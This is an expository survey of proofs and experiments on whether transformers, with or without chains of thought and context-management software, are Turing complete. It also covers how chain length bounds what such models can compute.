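The four entries already average to zero, so layer norm only divides by the length. Multiplying *x* and *y* by the same positive number therefore changes nothing. If the text has *N* tokens, attention supplies the head's cell as *h*/*N*. It can also supply 1/*N*, by averaging a value that is 1 at a special first token and 0 everywhere else. The hash of these two numbers no longer depends on *N*:

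$$\phi\!\left(\tfrac{h}{N},\tfrac{1}{N}\right)=\phi(h,1)$$

A special first token precedes 1011, so the tokens for steps 3, 7 and 8 are the eighth, twelfth and thirteenth in the text. Before step 9, cell 2 therefore appears as 2/8 in the record of step 3, 2/12 in the record of step 7 and 2/13 in the current head position. The hash turns all three into the same vector, (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10.

To compare two cells *q* and *k*, attention takes the dot product of their hashes:

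$$\phi(q,1)\cdot\phi(k,1)=\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the directions of (*q*, 1) and (*k*, 1). It equals 1 only if $(qk+1)^2=(q^2+1)(k^2+1)$, which simplifies to $(q-k)^2=0$. The score is therefore highest exactly when the cells are the same.

The drawback is that distant neighbouring cells have almost the same direction. Cells 2 and 3 give 0.990, while cells 999 and 1,000 fall short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. In general, Merrill and Sabharwal show that cells *k* − 1 and *k* fall short by at least 1/(2*k*⁴). The term that favours the latest match has to be smaller than that. They build it from the fractions 1/*N*, 1/(*N* − 1), 1/(*N* − 2) and 1/(*N* − 3), all of which attention can compute. Taking differences three times gives

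$$\frac{6}{N(N-1)(N-2)(N-3)}$$

One hundredth of this is below 1/(2*N*⁴) when *N* is at least 5, and shorter texts use a separate formula. Each earlier token receives a penalty of about this size, where *N* is that token's position in the text, so later tokens have smaller penalties. The text records fewer than *N* moves by its *N*-th token, so the head cannot have moved far enough for the penalty to outweigh the gap between neighbouring cells.

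For a text of a million tokens, the scores need about 81 binary digits. The number of digits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which log precision allows, but 81 is more than ordinary hardware provides. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the scores of neighbouring cells become indistinguishable around cell 60.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also assumes that attention is average-hard and that each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. It further assumes that layer norm can apply to a chosen part of a vector, whereas standard transformers normalise the whole vector. Under these assumptions, the model needs no position vectors, and simulating *t* steps of the machine takes *t* tokens.

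### Other places to keep the tape

In the original proof by Pérez and colleagues, the transformer has one part that reads the input and another that generates, and it feeds whole vectors back into itself. This matters for text generators, which feed back tokens, because a vector of fractions with unlimited precision can carry any amount of information, while a token is one of finitely many symbols. However, the proof needs vectors with only $2|Q|+4|\Sigma|+11$ entries for a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, or 31 entries for the machine that adds one.

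Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal relied on such vectors much more heavily. Their paper, *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020), simulates a recurrent neural network, an older type of network that updates one internal vector at every step. Siegelmann and Sontag had proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing complete if their numbers have unlimited precision. The transformer copies the recurrent network's internal vector into its own output vector at each step, so it is also Turing complete under the same condition.

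In Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, the tape is in the digits of a number. They write a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0. The string 1011 becomes

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{3}{64}+\frac{3}{256}=\frac{223}{256}$$

The network reads the first bit by computing 4*x* − 2 and limiting the result to the range 0 to 1, which here gives 1. It then removes that bit by multiplying *x* by 4 and subtracting the first digit. Two such numbers represent the tape, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest. Storing a thousand bits of tape in one number takes about two thousand binary digits, so this method fails at any fixed precision.

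Pérez and colleagues explain why their proof also needs growing precision. At fixed precision, position vectors can take only finitely many values, so they only enlarge the alphabet. Without positions, the model in their paper gives the same output for any two inputs that contain each symbol in the same proportions. For example, it cannot distinguish one *a* from two, so it cannot tell whether the number of *a*'s is odd or even.

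Li and Wang (2025) get around this limit in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* by simulating a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and appends one at the back. The queue is as long as the part of the tape the Turing machine uses, and it stores those cells in circular order, starting with the one under the head.

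When the Turing machine moves right, the Post machine removes the old symbol from the front of the queue and appends the new one at the back. The next cell is then at the front. Moving left is slower because the cell on the left is at the back. The Post machine has to move the other cells from the front to the back until the one it needs reaches the front.

A context window can serve as the queue. Each token holds a symbol and a state, and each pass adds a token at one end of the window and drops the oldest from the other. To simulate a step, the model needs the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. The oldest token is always at the same distance, so the model does not have to compute where the head is. Li and Wang use relative positions, so a token's score depends on how far back it is. In a window of *s* tokens, the oldest, at distance *s* − 1, gets a score of 2, the newest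 gets 1 and all others get 0. One attention layer picks out the token with a score of 2, and a feed-forward layer applies the transition table.

All the numbers are small constants, so the precision and the number of weights stay the same for inputs of every length. Only the window and the distance *s* − 1 change, and both follow an explicit formula. Because a single position has the highest score, the argument works with both hard and average-hard attention. Repeated passes can carry out any computation if the window is long enough, although a single pass of this kind cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

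*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an intermediate design. It keeps one token per step of the machine but replaces log precision with activations that take only three values. The network's depth and width must then grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Its attention layers find the machine's tape head without averaging over all earlier tokens.

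Each of these constructions lets precision, width, depth or the context window grow. *Position* (2026) points out that every member of a Turing-complete class must accept inputs of unbounded length, so it is unclear whether such proofs describe any deployable model.

### Why softmax was the hard case

The lookups above rely on attention that ignores everything except the best match, whereas softmax always gives the other positions some weight. If one position scores *g* higher than each of *n* others, its weight is

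$$\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-g}}$$

With *g* = 10, the best match gets half the weight among about 22,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. A model with fixed weights and vectors of limited length cannot make *g* arbitrarily large, so the weight on the correct symbol shrinks toward zero as the number of tokens grows. The layer-norm hash makes the problem worse, because the gap between neighbouring cells shrinks as the head moves away from its starting point.

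*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids lookups. Softmax is good at counting, because when the scores are equal it returns the fraction of positions where some condition holds, as it does to compute a majority. Two such fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the counts.

C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, is a small formal language for calculations of this kind. A C-RASP program can test whether the current token is a given symbol and count the positions so far where some condition holds. It can add counts, compare them and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Earlier work had shown how to translate each C-RASP program into a softmax transformer. Jiang and colleagues extended this to chains of thought by giving each possible token a C-RASP condition under which the model outputs it.

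They then needed a machine whose memory consists of counts, such as the counter machine Marvin Minsky had described in 1961. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters, each holding a whole number. Its next step depends on its state and on which counters are zero, and the step adds a fixed amount to each counter.

Such machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, because one counter can hold the contents of a tape as a large number. The bits 1011, for example, become 11. To append a 0, the machine doubles the number by repeatedly taking 1 from this counter and adding 2 to another. To remove the last bit, it halves the number similarly, and the remainder is the removed bit. A hundred bits can represent a number near $2^{100}$, so this can take an enormous number of steps, but Turing completeness does not require a machine to be fast.

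In the simulation, each generated token names the transition that the counter machine has just made. The current value of a counter is its starting value plus the total effect of all transitions so far:

$$\text{counter}=\text{starting value}+\sum_{\tau}(\text{change made by }\tau)\times(\text{number of tokens }\tau\text{ so far})$$

The order of the earlier tokens makes no difference. The last token gives the state, and counting gives the rest.

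Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s. It has two transitions, "subtract 2" and "accept". At each step, the model takes the number of *a*'s minus twice the number of "subtract 2" tokens so far. It outputs "subtract 2" if the difference is above zero and "accept" if it is zero. For *aaaa*, it outputs "subtract 2" twice and then "accept". For *aaa*, the difference goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where neither condition holds, so the run ends without accepting. C-RASP cannot solve this problem without a chain of thought.

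#### One letter, several letters and relative positions

An input that repeats a single letter is fully described by its length, so the counter machine can start from that number. Jiang and colleagues prove that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can then recognise every semi-decidable set of these inputs, for example the strings whose length is prime. The same holds if the letters come in a fixed order, such as all *a*'s before all *b*'s, or if their order doesn't affect the answer.

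The construction fails for arbitrary inputs. To recognise palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions) of length 2*k* over two letters, the model has to distinguish all $2^k$ possible first halves. The information about the first *k* tokens that is available to a C-RASP program at later positions fits into a number of bits proportional to log *k*, so the program can distinguish only polynomially many first halves. A chain of thought does not help, however long, because the model must generate it from the same limited information.

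Relative positions solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues add a fixed table that determines, for each pair of positions, whether something extra is added to the later position's attention score for the earlier one. To find the entries for position *j*, we write *j* in binary and drop everything up to and including the leftmost 0. The remaining bits show which positions at the start of the text to mark.

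For the input 1011, the model appends filler tokens until the marked positions are exactly those that contain a 1. This happens when the text is 43 tokens long, because 43 is 101011 in binary, and removing the leading "10" leaves 1011. The model then writes a special marker, and the number of tokens before it, 43, encodes where the 1s are. After doing the same for each other letter, the model has turned the input into a few numbers that a counter machine can use. The table is the same for every machine, so it contains no information about the particular computation.

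Two idealisations remain. First, the model multiplies all attention scores by log *n*, which changes $e^{-g}$ in the formula above to $n^{-g}$. If *g* is greater than 1, the combined weight of the other tokens shrinks as the text grows. Second, the feed-forward layers use units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, because two counts may differ by a single token in a very long text. Ordinary units can approximate this jump as closely as necessary for any fixed length, but not for all lengths at once. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under an idealised training procedure, a model trained on all inputs up to a sufficiently large length would generalise to all longer ones.

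Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, combined softmax with Li and Wang's queue. Under their rounding rules, softmax selects exactly one position, and the precision stays constant. But they assume the stored keys and values for earlier positions already contain the right entries when generation starts, and they do not prove that reading a prompt would produce them.

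| Proof | Attention | Precision | How the model recovers the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | average-hard | unlimited | looks up the last write to the current cell |
| Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal | average-hard | unlimited | reads the digits of a fraction |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | average-hard | logarithmic | looks up the last write with the layer-norm hash |
| Li and Wang | hard or average-hard | constant | reads the oldest token in the window |
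| Jiang and colleagues | softmax, scaled by log *n* | logarithmic | counts the transitions so far |

### From transition table to weights

These proofs show how to construct the weights, and a computer program can carry out the construction. The program reads a transition table and lists the tokens that the machine can produce. It then fills in the attention matrices, which are the same for every machine apart from their size, and adds one feed-forward unit for each line of the table. The machine that adds one needs seven tokens for its steps, two for the input bits and an end token, along with eight units for its table. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the program writes one condition for each pair of transitions that can occur one after the other.

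Applying this construction to a universal Turing machine gives a single transformer that can run any program given in its prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves the same result with a different construction.

Li and Wang's construction also needs the length of the window, which depends on how much tape the machine will use. No algorithm can compute a sufficient length for every machine and input. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running the machine until it halted, used more tape than the computed length, or repeated a configuration. Constructions that read the whole text do not need this length in advance.

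A Turing machine must also be able to simulate the transformer, or transformers might compute more than Turing machines do. Pérez and colleagues therefore require that a Turing machine can quickly compute the token and position vectors and recognise the signal to stop. Otherwise, the position vectors could encode the answers to an undecidable problem.

When the translation is computable, a program can take any Turing machine and input and build a transformer that generates its end token on that input if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a transformer stops would therefore solve the halting problem.

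## How many tokens does a computation need, and do trained models use them?

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, so a limit on the length of the chain of thought works like a limit on running time. The table shows what a log-precision transformer can solve under different limits when its prompt has *n* tokens.

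| Tokens allowed | The model can solve at least | The model can solve at most |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log *n* | what a single pass can solve | TC0 |
| proportional to *n* | every regular language and every problem that takes a Turing machine linear time | problems that take roughly quadratic time and linear memory |
| any fixed power of *n* | every problem in P | P |
| no limit | everything that a Turing machine can compute | the same |

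### Why a short chain stays shallow

A chain of log *n* tokens takes log *n* passes, one after another, which looks like too much for a circuit of constant depth. Li and colleagues showed that the circuit can test every possible chain at the same time instead. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens, as it does for the machine that adds one, and the chain has $\log_2 n$ of them. The number of possible chains is then polynomial:

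$$10^{\log_2 n}=n^{\log_2 10}\approx n^{3.3}$$

For each candidate chain, the circuit contains one copy of the single-pass circuit per token. The copy for the fifth token reads the prompt and the candidate's first four tokens, and checks that the model would write the fifth one next. The copies can run in parallel because the candidate already contains the output of the earlier passes. For each candidate, an AND gate combines these checks with a test that the candidate's answer is yes, and an OR gate combines the results for all candidates. Under greedy decoding, only the chain that the model would write passes all its checks. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) note in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that this construction adds only two levels to the depth of the single-pass circuit.

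For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the circuit tests about ten billion chains. If the chains had *n* tokens instead of log *n*, there would be $10^n$ candidates, and the circuit would no longer have polynomial size. By the same argument, constant-precision transformers with chains of logarithmic length stay inside AC0.

A short chain can still help a particular model. An *L*-layer model of fixed width cannot look up values through *L* successive tables in one pass, but the task becomes easy if the model writes down each result. The theorem implies only that some other constant-depth circuit could do the same work without a chain.

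### Linear, polynomial and unlimited chains

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states and no tape can recognise in one reading. A transformer can recognise any regular language with *n* + 1 tokens, where *n* is the length of the input, by writing the machine's state after each input symbol and then whether the machine accepts the string. Tracking five cups as they are swapped is an example, with 120 states. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of thought of linear length can therefore recognise some regular languages that no chain of logarithmic length can. At constant precision this holds without any unproven assumption, because the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s is a regular language outside AC0.

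The upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. A chain of *t* tokens takes about *n* + *t* passes, and each pass compares its queries with at most *n* + *t* stored keys. The numbers have few bits, so the run takes roughly $(n+t)^2$ steps. To save memory, the machine can store only the tokens and recompute everything else for each pass. A pass computable in uniform TC0 needs only logarithmic memory, which the machine can reuse, so the run fits into about *t* + log *n* cells.

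A chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input therefore can't handle all context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, unless some algorithm can do so in nearly quadratic time. The known algorithms are slower.

Transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. A chain of $n^c$ tokens can simulate $n^c$ steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can simulate the chain in roughly $n^{2c}$ steps, which is still polynomial.

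The gap between *t* and *t*² remains for any particular budget. Merrill and Sabharwal argued in 2023 that nobody could improve their memory bound by much without a fundamental advance in complexity theory. Ryan Williams made such an advance in 2025 by showing that a Turing machine can redo any *t*-step computation with about $\sqrt{t\log t}$ tape cells. His result doesn't lower the bound for transformers, but it removes the old reason for thinking the bound nearly optimal.

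No budget fixed in advance is enough for everything. For any computable limit, even $2^{2^n}$ tokens, some decidable problem takes longer.

### One token per gate

Li and colleagues relate the number of tokens to circuit gates instead of machine steps. A transformer with constant precision and vectors of length proportional to log *n* can evaluate any circuit of polynomial size *T* with about *T* tokens, one for the output of each gate.

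For example, this circuit tests whether two bits differ:

- gate 3 is (bit 1 AND bit 2)
- gate 4 is NOT gate 3
- gate 5 is (bit 1 OR bit 2)
- gate 6 is (gate 4 AND gate 5)

For the prompt 1, 0, the model writes 0, 1, 1, 1. The position vector at each place contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the values at those positions, and the feed-forward layer combines them. Each pass evaluates only one gate, however deep the circuit is, because the values that gate needs are already in the text.

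This construction encodes the circuit in the position vectors, so the model needs different vectors for each prompt length. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve every problem that polynomial-size circuits can, even when no algorithm can generate those circuits. This includes all of P and some problems outside it, but a model that uses the same weights for all prompt lengths can't solve the problems outside P.

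Li and colleagues also showed that if the vectors' dimension can grow polynomially with input length, each token at log precision adds as much computational power as one circuit gate that can compute any TC0 function.

### Running ordinary programs

Turing machines are slow compared with real computers because the head has to move one cell at a time to reach the data it needs, while a real computer can jump to any memory address. A program that takes *t* steps on a real computer can take about *t*² on a Turing machine, so a chain of thought that simulates the Turing machine can be needlessly long.

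Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, imitate the computer directly. Whenever the program writes to memory, the model writes the address and the new value into the text in binary. To read an address, the model uses attention to find the latest entry for it. If *t* is polynomial in *n*, a program of *t* steps takes at most about $t(\log n)^2$ tokens, or *t* log *n* if it doesn't multiply or divide. A chain that writes out a value of log *n* bits at each step can't improve on *t* log *n*, because each value takes about log *n* tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

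The construction uses hard attention and vectors whose length grows with $(\log n)^2$. With vectors of fixed length, the paper obtains similar results only by adding a recurrent layer to the model or by feeding back vectors instead of tokens.

### Problems that need long chains

Simulation also gives lower bounds on chain length. If a problem takes a Turing machine at least $n^6$ steps, no chain much shorter than $n^3$ can solve it, because a Turing machine could simulate that chain in fewer than $n^6$ steps. Such problems exist, but for most familiar problems in P, the proven lower bounds on running time are too weak for this argument to give a useful bound.

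Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved much stronger bounds for models with hard attention:

| Problem | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s among *n* bits odd or even? | *n* | *n* |
| What is the middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit binary numbers? | *n* | *n* log *n* |
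| What is the median of *n* numbers? | *n* | *n* |
| Does a path connect two points in a network with *E* links and *V* points? | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

A hard-attention layer reads one position at a time, and every bit matters to odd-or-even, but these two facts don't prove that odd-or-even takes *n* tokens. Every bit can also matter to whether all the bits are 1, yet a single attention calculation can check this by looking for a 0. The choice of position can depend on the whole prompt, so the proof has to rule out choices that would give the answer in fewer tokens.

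Amiri and colleagues fix part of the prompt so that the rest doesn't affect the model's output. They first show that one can fix a small share of the bits, say 10%, so that each vector computed from the prompt depends on at most *c* of the unfixed bits, where *c* doesn't grow with *n*.

The proof then goes through the chain token by token. The first generated token depends on at most *c* open bits, so we fix those. At the position of a generated token, the query for each attention calculation is already fixed. We pick a prompt position and a setting of the open bits that together give the highest possible score. This score depends on at most *c* open bits, and once we fix them as chosen, attention reads that position whatever the other bits are.

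Doing this for every attention calculation in every layer fixes the next token. Suppose this requires fixing at most 1,000 prompt bits per token. For a chain of *n*/10,000 tokens, that is at most another 10% of the prompt. The model's answer is now fixed, but 80% of the bits are still open, and flipping any one of them changes the correct answer. The model must therefore be wrong on some prompt. The same contradiction arises for every chain whose length grows more slowly than *n*, once *n* is large enough.

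The tokens also have to contain intermediate results. A chain of dots gives the model more passes but no new information, and the model would need more than polynomially many dots to solve odd-or-even. Because the dots are fixed in advance, processing them one at a time is equivalent to processing a longer prompt in a single pass.

These bounds depend heavily on hard attention. A suitable log-precision model can tell odd from even without a chain of thought, because it can count. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves linear bounds for a different idealisation, in which only a summary of *a* bits and a fixed number of attended tokens can pass from the text before any cut to the text after it.

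In that setting, deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even is easy, because a one-bit summary is enough, but deciding whether more than half the bits are 1 takes a chain whose length grows linearly with the prompt. A summary of *a* bits has only $2^a$ possible values, so among more than $2^a$ possible beginnings of the prompt, two must share a summary. Decoy tokens, which are the same in both beginnings, absorb the attention at every step, so the model writes the same chain and the same answer for both. Some continuation of the text makes the correct answers differ, so the model gets one of them wrong. Each further token in the chain requires more decoys, and a prompt of *n* tokens has room for enough of them only if the chain is shorter than some fixed fraction of *n*.

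Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of attention allows much shorter chains that training can also find.

### What weights can do and what training finds

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper bounds hold for every trained model, but their constructions don't imply that a model can learn to use its chain of thought.

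A transformer can solve the odd-or-even problem in a single pass. But when Li and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on the final answer alone, accuracy was about 50% on inputs of length 15 or more, no better than guessing. One-layer models succeeded only when training also included the running answers.

Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation in 2024. Flipping any bit changes the answer, and a transformer that is so sensitive to every bit of a long input works only if its weights are tuned very precisely. Training has difficulty reaching such weights. With a chain of thought, each token depends on only a few others, so the problem largely disappears.

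### Training with and without a chain

Li and colleagues' main experiments tested problems that seem to require serial work. They trained transformers with 1 to 12 layers from random weights, using a million batches of 64 fresh examples, and compared three kinds of training:

- *Answer only:* the model learns to give the final answer directly.
- *Chain:* the model learns to write each intermediate result and reads it back.
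- *Hint:* the model learns to predict the intermediate results but never reads them back.

The hint version is a control. If chains helped only because their intermediate results give more information during training, hints would work just as well.

One task was to combine a list of rearrangements of five items, like the cups. When trained only on the final answers, every model with at least two layers got lists of three right. For lists of six or more, accuracy was between 20% and 23% at every depth, about what guessing among five items would give. Combining six rearrangements takes only three rounds of pairing, so twelve layers should have been more than enough. The failure on these short lists is therefore better evidence about training than about the limits of TC0.

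The other task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. Starting from 2 with the prime 997, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731. Cryptographers rely on a version of this problem because they know no parallel shortcut for it. Answer-only accuracy fell with length, and extra layers helped only on short inputs:

| Layers | Length 6 | Length 30 | Length 126 |
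|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 40% | 16% | 11% |
| 12 | 52% | 17% | 11% |

With a chain, models with few layers solved both tasks, and one layer was enough for repeated squaring. A chain counted as correct only if every token in it was right. Hints helped somewhat but far less than chains, especially in models with few layers. Reading the intermediate results back therefore provides a benefit that hints do not.

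*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) connects such results to the theory for models trained by any method. Without the content of its chain, a model can be no more accurate than the best shallow circuit for the task. If a chain raises accuracy above that limit, no shallow computation could have produced it, even approximately. Producing such a chain takes a sequence of steps that build on earlier results, and longer inputs require longer sequences. This holds even if people can't read the chain.

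### Where the chain comes from

Li and colleagues wrote the correct chains and trained the models to reproduce them. Eran Malach showed in 2024 that even linear next-token predictors, which are far simpler than transformers, can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if the training examples contain suitable intermediate steps. The difficulty is then producing the examples, because someone must already know an algorithm for the task.

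Two later proofs analyze the training process, each for a narrow task. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) considers a model that has to recover hidden weights from examples in its prompt, and proves that training with a chain of thought teaches the model to improve its estimate step by step.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the reverse process, in which a model learns to work without its chain. Each intermediate result in its task combines two earlier ones. Training replaces half of the chain with padding, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and at each stage another layer computes the missing steps. The network's depth therefore limits how much of the chain this method can remove.

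### Longer inputs than in training

A model that has learned an algorithm should also work on inputs longer than any in its training data. Hou and colleagues pursued this in 2024 with Turing Programs, a format in which each step of the chain copies the previous tape with a small change. According to Jiang and colleagues, Hou and colleagues' guarantee for longer inputs holds only if no sequence of a certain fixed length occurs twice in the text, which is unrealistic for long inputs. The Turing Programs construction is also written in RASP, a programming language that imitates transformers, and not in softmax transformers.

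Jiang and colleagues tested their construction on five arithmetic tasks: recognising primes and powers of two, and checking divisions, greatest common divisors and products. They built counter machines for each task and trained transformers from random weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens. The table gives the range of accuracies across the tasks.

| How the input represents numbers | Length 1–100 | Length 101–200 | Length 201–300 |
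|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without relative positions | 64–95% | 0.02–0.4% | 0% |

This matches the theory, in which binary inputs need position information but repeated letters do not. Tests at the training lengths can be misleading. The model for primes, in the last row, was right 95% of the time up to length 100 and almost never beyond it.

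Success at three times the training length is only weak evidence of success at all lengths. Jiang and colleagues' theorem applies to an idealised learner that always finds the simplest model that fits the data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and the theorem doesn't give a sufficient training length.

### When the chain is slightly too short

Gai and colleagues trained a three-layer model to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, modulo 11. The model learned to write the first *L* of the 20 steps and then give the answer, with *L* varied across experiments. Accuracy stayed low for short chains, then rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps. With 19 or 20 steps, the model did as well as when an outside program checked each step and backtracked after mistakes.

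The same paper also reports attempts to train models to carry out such searches themselves. Transformers with about 680,000 parameters learned from written records of searches that solved small box-pushing puzzles. Models the same size as the one inside the search procedure never reached the procedure's accuracy, even with more data or longer training, but larger models did.

Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to limited expressive power and prove that a model whose chain of thought has logarithmic length cannot carry out every graph search unless TC0 contains harder problems than most researchers expect. But the trained models wrote out their searches in long chains, which the theorem doesn't cover. Larger models may have succeeded because they can express more or because they are easier to train.

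## Is a deployed language model Turing complete?

The constructions so far let the context window, the precision or the network itself grow with the computation. In a deployed model all three are fixed, so the model is not Turing complete on its own. The complete product could be Turing complete, depending on how the software around the model determines what the model reads in each pass and where the rest of the text goes.

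*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the fact that a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible windows. If the software shows the model only the latest million tokens and always picks the most probable next one, the text must return to an earlier window within that many steps and then repeat forever. Questions about the model's future text are therefore decidable in principle.

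Broad claims are still common. *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) describes the transformer as a fully programmable computer. Chiang and colleagues call "Transformers are Turing-complete" too informal and replace it with a statement that specifies average-hard attention, position vectors and intermediate steps. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour argued in a 2024 blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, that the published claims are all misleading. The post inspired Cui, Wei and He to write *Position*, which formalizes the objection as theorems.

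### What the context manager adds

*Position* describes a deployed product as a fixed system with three parts. The model *T* turns a window of *N* tokens into probabilities for the next token, and the decoding rule *D* picks one. The context manager *C* is the procedure that keeps the text in a string *r*, chooses which tokens *w* go into the window, and updates *r* after each new token *x*:

$$w=C_w(r),\qquad x=D(T(w)),\qquad r\leftarrow C_r(x,r)$$

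All three parts stay the same for every input, and only *r* may grow. Such systems are Turing complete only if, for each Turing machine, a single system computes the same function as that machine on inputs of every length.

A context manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing complete regardless of what the model did. *Position* therefore allows only simple managers, which can take tokens from the front of the string, add tokens at the end, shift the window by a fixed amount and call the model.

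#### Summarising old text

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex have a command that replaces earlier text with a short summary. In the version that *Position* analyzes, the manager prompts the model for a summary whenever the context window is nearly full. The manager then replaces the text in the window with the summary and loads more of the input.

This limits the system to constant memory, an amount that doesn't depend on the length of the input. To prove it, we simulate the system on a Turing machine that reads its input once from left to right. The machine needs *N* cells for the window and a fixed number of cells to compute a pass. It never needs to reread its input, because the system can't access text it has already summarised. Machines with constant memory recognise only regular languages.

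A language model whose only memory is a fixed context window cannot determine whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are the same. A window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 16.6 million bits. There are more possible first halves of 17 million bits than possible windows, so two different first halves must leave the same contents in the window. The model then gives the same answer for both, even when the second half matches only one of them. For similar reasons, it cannot recognise all palindromes or check all additions of binary numbers.

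The limit applies only if the assistant can't return to the original text after summarising it. An assistant that can reopen a summarised file has more memory than its context window.

#### Adding new tokens to a queue

Another kind of manager treats the text as a queue. The model reads the first *N* tokens, then the manager adds the model's output to the end of the text and removes the first token. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini introduced this procedure in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) to handle inputs longer than the window. They acknowledge that it may look peculiar, because models are trained to predict the token right after the window, but here the output goes to the end of the whole text.

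Each step adds one token to the queue and removes one, so the queue never changes length. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the system with memory proportional to the input length *n*.

It also has at least that much, because Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a queue with a window of only two tokens can simulate any Turing machine that uses linear memory. One way is to have each token represent a tape cell and record the machine's state on the token for the cell under the head. Updating a cell requires knowing both its neighbours, because the head may arrive from either side, but the window shows only two tokens.

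The system can solve this by going round the queue twice for each step of the machine. On the first round, the model replaces each token with one that records the contents of its cell and the next. On the second, two neighbouring tokens together cover three cells, so the model can output the new content of the middle one. The model also records the old content, which is necessary for the last update of the round. Each step of the machine takes about 2*n* passes.

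The model only has to compute a function of two tokens, and *Position* shows that a one-layer softmax transformer can compute any such function. Its two attention heads, which are parallel attention calculations, read the tokens *a* and *b* in different proportions. If the tokens differ, one head returns 73% of *a*'s vector plus 27% of *b*'s, and the other returns the reverse. Multiplying the first result by *e* and subtracting the second cancels *b*'s vector and leaves a multiple of *a*'s. The feed-forward layer then has one unit for each possible pair of tokens. Softmax causes no difficulty here because the number of tokens sharing the attention never grows.

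Linear memory is enough to compare two halves of a text. It is also enough to decide whether a formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* …" is true, though this may take exponentially many steps. No single log-precision pass can do this for formulas of every length. Turing completeness requires more than linear memory, because some decidable problems provably cannot be solved with that much.

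#### Two tokens at a time, or a memory

If the model may output two tokens for each one the manager removes, the queue can grow. When the head reaches the end of the tape, the model outputs an extra blank cell. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that this makes the system Turing complete, still with a window of two tokens.

The model doesn't have to produce two tokens in one call. *Position* describes a manager that calls the model twice on the same pair of tokens, with a different control token in front each time. The manager then adds both outputs to the queue and removes one token. Adding one token to the window and slightly changing the loop around the model is enough to turn a linear-memory system into a Turing-complete one.

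A memory that the model can read and write has the same effect.

| How the software treats old text | Power of the system, with window and precision fixed |
|---|---|
| keeps only the latest *N* tokens | constant memory |
| replaces it with a summary | at most constant memory |
| keeps it in a queue, adding one token for each one removed | exactly linear memory |
| keeps it in a queue, adding one or two tokens for each one removed | any Turing machine |
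| lets the model read and write an external memory | any Turing machine |

### Running a universal machine on existing models

Schuurmans used the last of these arrangements to run a universal Turing machine on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing Google model, without changing its weights. The machine, U15,2, has 15 states and two symbols, which gives 30 combinations of state and symbol, one of which halts it.

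The external memory stores values under names. It holds each tape cell under its number, the head's position under "i" and the next prompt under "op". Each state of the machine has its own prompt. In each cycle, a short program fetches the prompt and inserts into it the symbol under the head. The model answers with a few assignments, such as writing 1 to the current cell, adding 1 to "i" and selecting the prompt for the next state. The program carries these out and starts the next cycle.

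This makes correctness easy to check, because the model can only receive about thirty different prompts. If it answers each one correctly, every run of the machine is correct, by induction on the number of cycles.

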